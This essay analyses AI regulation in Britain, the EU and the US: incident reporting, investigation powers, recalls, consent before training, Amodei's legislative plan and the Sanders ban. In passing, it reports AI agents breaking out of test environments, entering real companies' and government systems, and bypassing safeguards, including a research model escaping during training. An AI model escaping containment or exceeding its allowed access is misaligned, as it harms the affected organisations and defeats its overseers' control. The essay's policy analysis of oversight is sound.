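Britain has no mandatory system for reporting AI incidents. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, included rapid incident reporting in four principles for AI, alongside human control, independent verification and using AI for good. He described the principles as the start of a conversation, and they have no legal force.

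### Investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. Its conclusions can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies and witnesses have less reason to be defensive.

An AI investigator would also need the exact version of the model, its instructions and the full record of what it did. Anthropic learned much of what it knows about its intrusions by replaying them from different points, which a developer could not do after deleting or retraining the model. Investigators would therefore need the power to order developers to preserve the model, much as crash investigators secure a wreck.

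Neither the EU nor the US has such a board for AI. Authorities that enforce other laws are investigating the 2026 intrusions instead, mainly to determine whether a company broke the law.

The EU AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that formal investigations could open that month.

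The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (October 2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

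The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits a case in which a company promised customers a safeguard it didn't have. It suits the intrusions less well, because most of the organisations the agents entered were not customers and had received no promises.

#### Whether EU law covers research tests

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the intrusions, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

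The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents entered real companies' computers. It could add that developers of models with systemic risk must also deal with risks that arise from development. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before its release.

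The argument about development seems stronger. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The companies meant most of these tests to be simulations. On a literal reading, a developer that openly tested an agent on the internet would have more duties than one whose agent got out of a supposedly sealed test, which would reward carelessness. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when it was tested.

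### Recall or halt

In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

A vehicle recall works because each vehicle has an identification number and usually a registered owner who wants it repaired. A recall reduces the risk even if some owners don't respond. If owners bring in 700 of 1,000 recalled cars, the other 300 are still dangerous, but their number can't grow.

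The AI Act allows the Commission to recall a model, but this power can do little about copies of the weights that are already on people's own computers. If a million people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it when the developer asks, the remaining 1,000 copies can become a million again within days. Nobody keeps a register of the copies, they work without an internet connection, and the people most likely to keep one include those who want it for something harmful.

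A developer that runs its model as an online service can withdraw it from every customer at once, which is much faster than recalling a car. But stopping the model may create new hazards, and the system view is the better guide to these. Engineers design a reactor to shut down into a safe state, whereas a hospital that relies on a model for triage may have no safe way to continue without it. A regulator with the power to halt a model would need to know who depends on it, and those users would need a fallback.

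### Control over training and internal use

Britain's nuclear regulator starts regulating a power station long before it contains fuel. At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, the builders needed the regulator's consent to pour the concrete base for the first reactor, because a flaw there would be very hard to correct later.

The decision view supports similar hold points for AI, since a model may behave dangerously during training or while its developer uses it privately. OpenAI's research model escaped during training in September 2026, when it had no customers. A regulator could require developers to get its consent before they start a large training run, give the model access to their own networks, or use it to help build a successor.

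Concrete is easier to inspect than an AI model because engineers know what strength it needs, while developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Consent to start training would therefore have to depend mostly on how well the developer can isolate the model, monitor it and stop the run. The regulator would have to look again as the model's abilities became clear.

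### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The business committee's report lists ten things missing from Britain's arrangements, so it is a useful test of how the views lead to powers. The committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from four AI companies and the AI Security Institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

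The table matches each gap with the view that best justifies filling it. The committee doesn't use these categories itself.

| Gap | View | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | System | Society decides what risk is tolerable |
| Legal power to get access to models | Decision | The danger may be visible only in the model |
| Independent verification of safety claims | All three | Developers have an interest in the result |
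| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Decision and system | Models can cause harm before release, and barriers can prevent it |
| Safety evidence before release | Decision | The first harm may be very large |
| Mandatory incident reporting | System | Controllers need feedback |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Decision and system | A model may be dangerous, or people may be using it dangerously |
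| Safeguards for irreversible release | Decision | Nobody can recall weights |
| Liability and redress | System | Responsibility is spread among several organisations |
| Protection for whistleblowers | System | Staff may be the only people who see a problem |

None of the gaps depends mainly on the reliability view. The committee's main concern is the most advanced models, and its examples are agents that broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards.

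The order of the list also matters, because a regulator can't judge evidence before release, or know when to halt a model, until somebody has defined acceptable risk. The committee says this decision must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

The committee would give the new powers to a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. It also thinks Britain may need to combine targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

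A general duty to prevent harm would be familiar to British engineers. Since 1974, employers have had to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not a regulation mentions the danger. This approach suits general-purpose models, because no legislator can list everything they might do. But it leaves developers unsure how much they must do, so courts or regulators have to decide case by case.

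Digital rights and redress would help the refused applicants in Case B more than access to advanced models would. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their models, although those organisations are often less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. In Case B that might be the benefits office, which wrote the specification, or a supplier that knew the model was unsuitable.

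The British government has not committed to any of these proposals. Narayan, the AI minister, told Byrne in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping the full range of possible interventions under consideration (Narayan, 2026).

### Amodei's plan

In late November, Amodei proposed five elements for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in more detail:

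- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train an advanced model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks from biology, hacking, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Evaluators would work inside every company at the frontier.
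- A "speed limit" would stop models from improving their successors without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The plan is based almost entirely on the decision view. It would cover Cases C and D, but not the robot in Case A or the benefits model in Case B. It would go further than the EU's law by letting the government directly block training and internal use.

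One form of the speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic already waits 14 days. If a company needs 120 days to produce each generation and relies on the latest model throughout, it would produce about 3.0 generations a year with no wait, 2.7 with a 14-day wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. The effect would also depend on the definition of a much stronger model, since a developer could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

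Amodei opposes a general pause. He considers it infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

### The proposed US ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

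The bill takes the decision view to its conclusion that nobody should build such a system if it can't be shown to be safe. Under a ban, officials would not have to judge evidence about each superintelligent system, but they would still have to decide which systems the ban covered. Reason objects that the precursor traits already fit existing products. If the traits were defined more narrowly, a developer might build a banned system before anyone knew it. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

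Neither proposal is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek he expected President Trump's administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate with Democrats on AI safety.

### The objection from regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry steers its regulator towards its own interests (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). In September, Sacks had suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which drew attention to AI risks, was "orchestrated" (*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas, 2026).

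Rules can favour large companies. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, and all of it at a start-up with sales of $20 million. Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is leading the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

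Legislators can partly address this by exempting companies whose spending is below a high threshold. That protects start-ups, but the largest developers would still know more than the regulator and could influence its tests. The danger is greater if the industry also runs the regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that is funded by US brokers and supervises them under the oversight of a government agency.

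However, Sacks's alternative gives companies even more control. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he considers safety the developers' responsibility. Under that arrangement, each developer decides what to test, what counts as passing and what to publish. Amodei replies that even if most companies were careful, a single company that wasn't could endanger the public. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the details of his plan, but it doesn't make that argument wrong.

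### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

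Resilience means that people and organisations can withstand an attack or failure and recover from it. A hospital that has repaired its software and practised working on paper is safer from hackers, whichever AI model they use, if any. A regulator that blocks one company's release does nothing about models that are already public or come from another country. If officials focus mostly on a handful of developers, hospitals may still be using old software when an attack comes.

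This is a strong argument for spending more on resilience, but a weaker one against new powers. Hospitals need time to repair their systems, and delaying a model's release can give them that time. They also need to know which weaknesses the model can find, and its developer usually learns this first. The business committee notes that finding vulnerabilities protects services only if those services can identify the affected systems and install the fixes. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, so some may not have much time.

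Resilience also helps less against some harms than others. A company can restore stolen or deleted data from a backup, but a vaccine may arrive too late for many victims of a biological weapon.

The disagreement partly depends on how quickly AI will improve. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, the AI Security Institute said capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but called this highly uncertain. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about the pace, institutions will have longer to adapt, and emergency powers over training will matter less. Access and incident reports would be useful either way, because they would help officials find out who is right.

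### One body or two

If one body both tested and regulated models, it could act on its findings immediately. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. The group complained that the AI Security Institute's tests are disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Combining the roles would also prevent two bodies from competing for the few people who can test advanced models.

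Developers would be more open with a tester that is separate from the regulator, which is why Germany decided that its institute would not regulate. This openness matters less once a regulator can demand the model and the test records, although a developer's staff can still choose how much to explain.

Separation has another advantage that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. A regulator that has approved a model has a reason to defend its decision if something goes wrong. Partly to avoid this kind of conflict, Congress in 1975 made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The board can now blame the FAA's rules for a crash as freely as it blames an airline.

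In the same year, Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Combining promotion with regulation creates a worse conflict than combining testing with regulation. The American AI centre has a similar conflict, because the government has asked it both to test companies' models and to protect those companies from burdensome foreign rules.

The business committee's proposal for a separate regulator is therefore reasonable, provided that the regulator has its own right of access and doesn't depend on what the institute chooses to pass on. The institute should have to report only the most severe dangers. The regulator could pay the institute to carry out technical tests, so that Britain would not need two laboratories. If a model that had passed those tests caused serious harm, another body would have to investigate.
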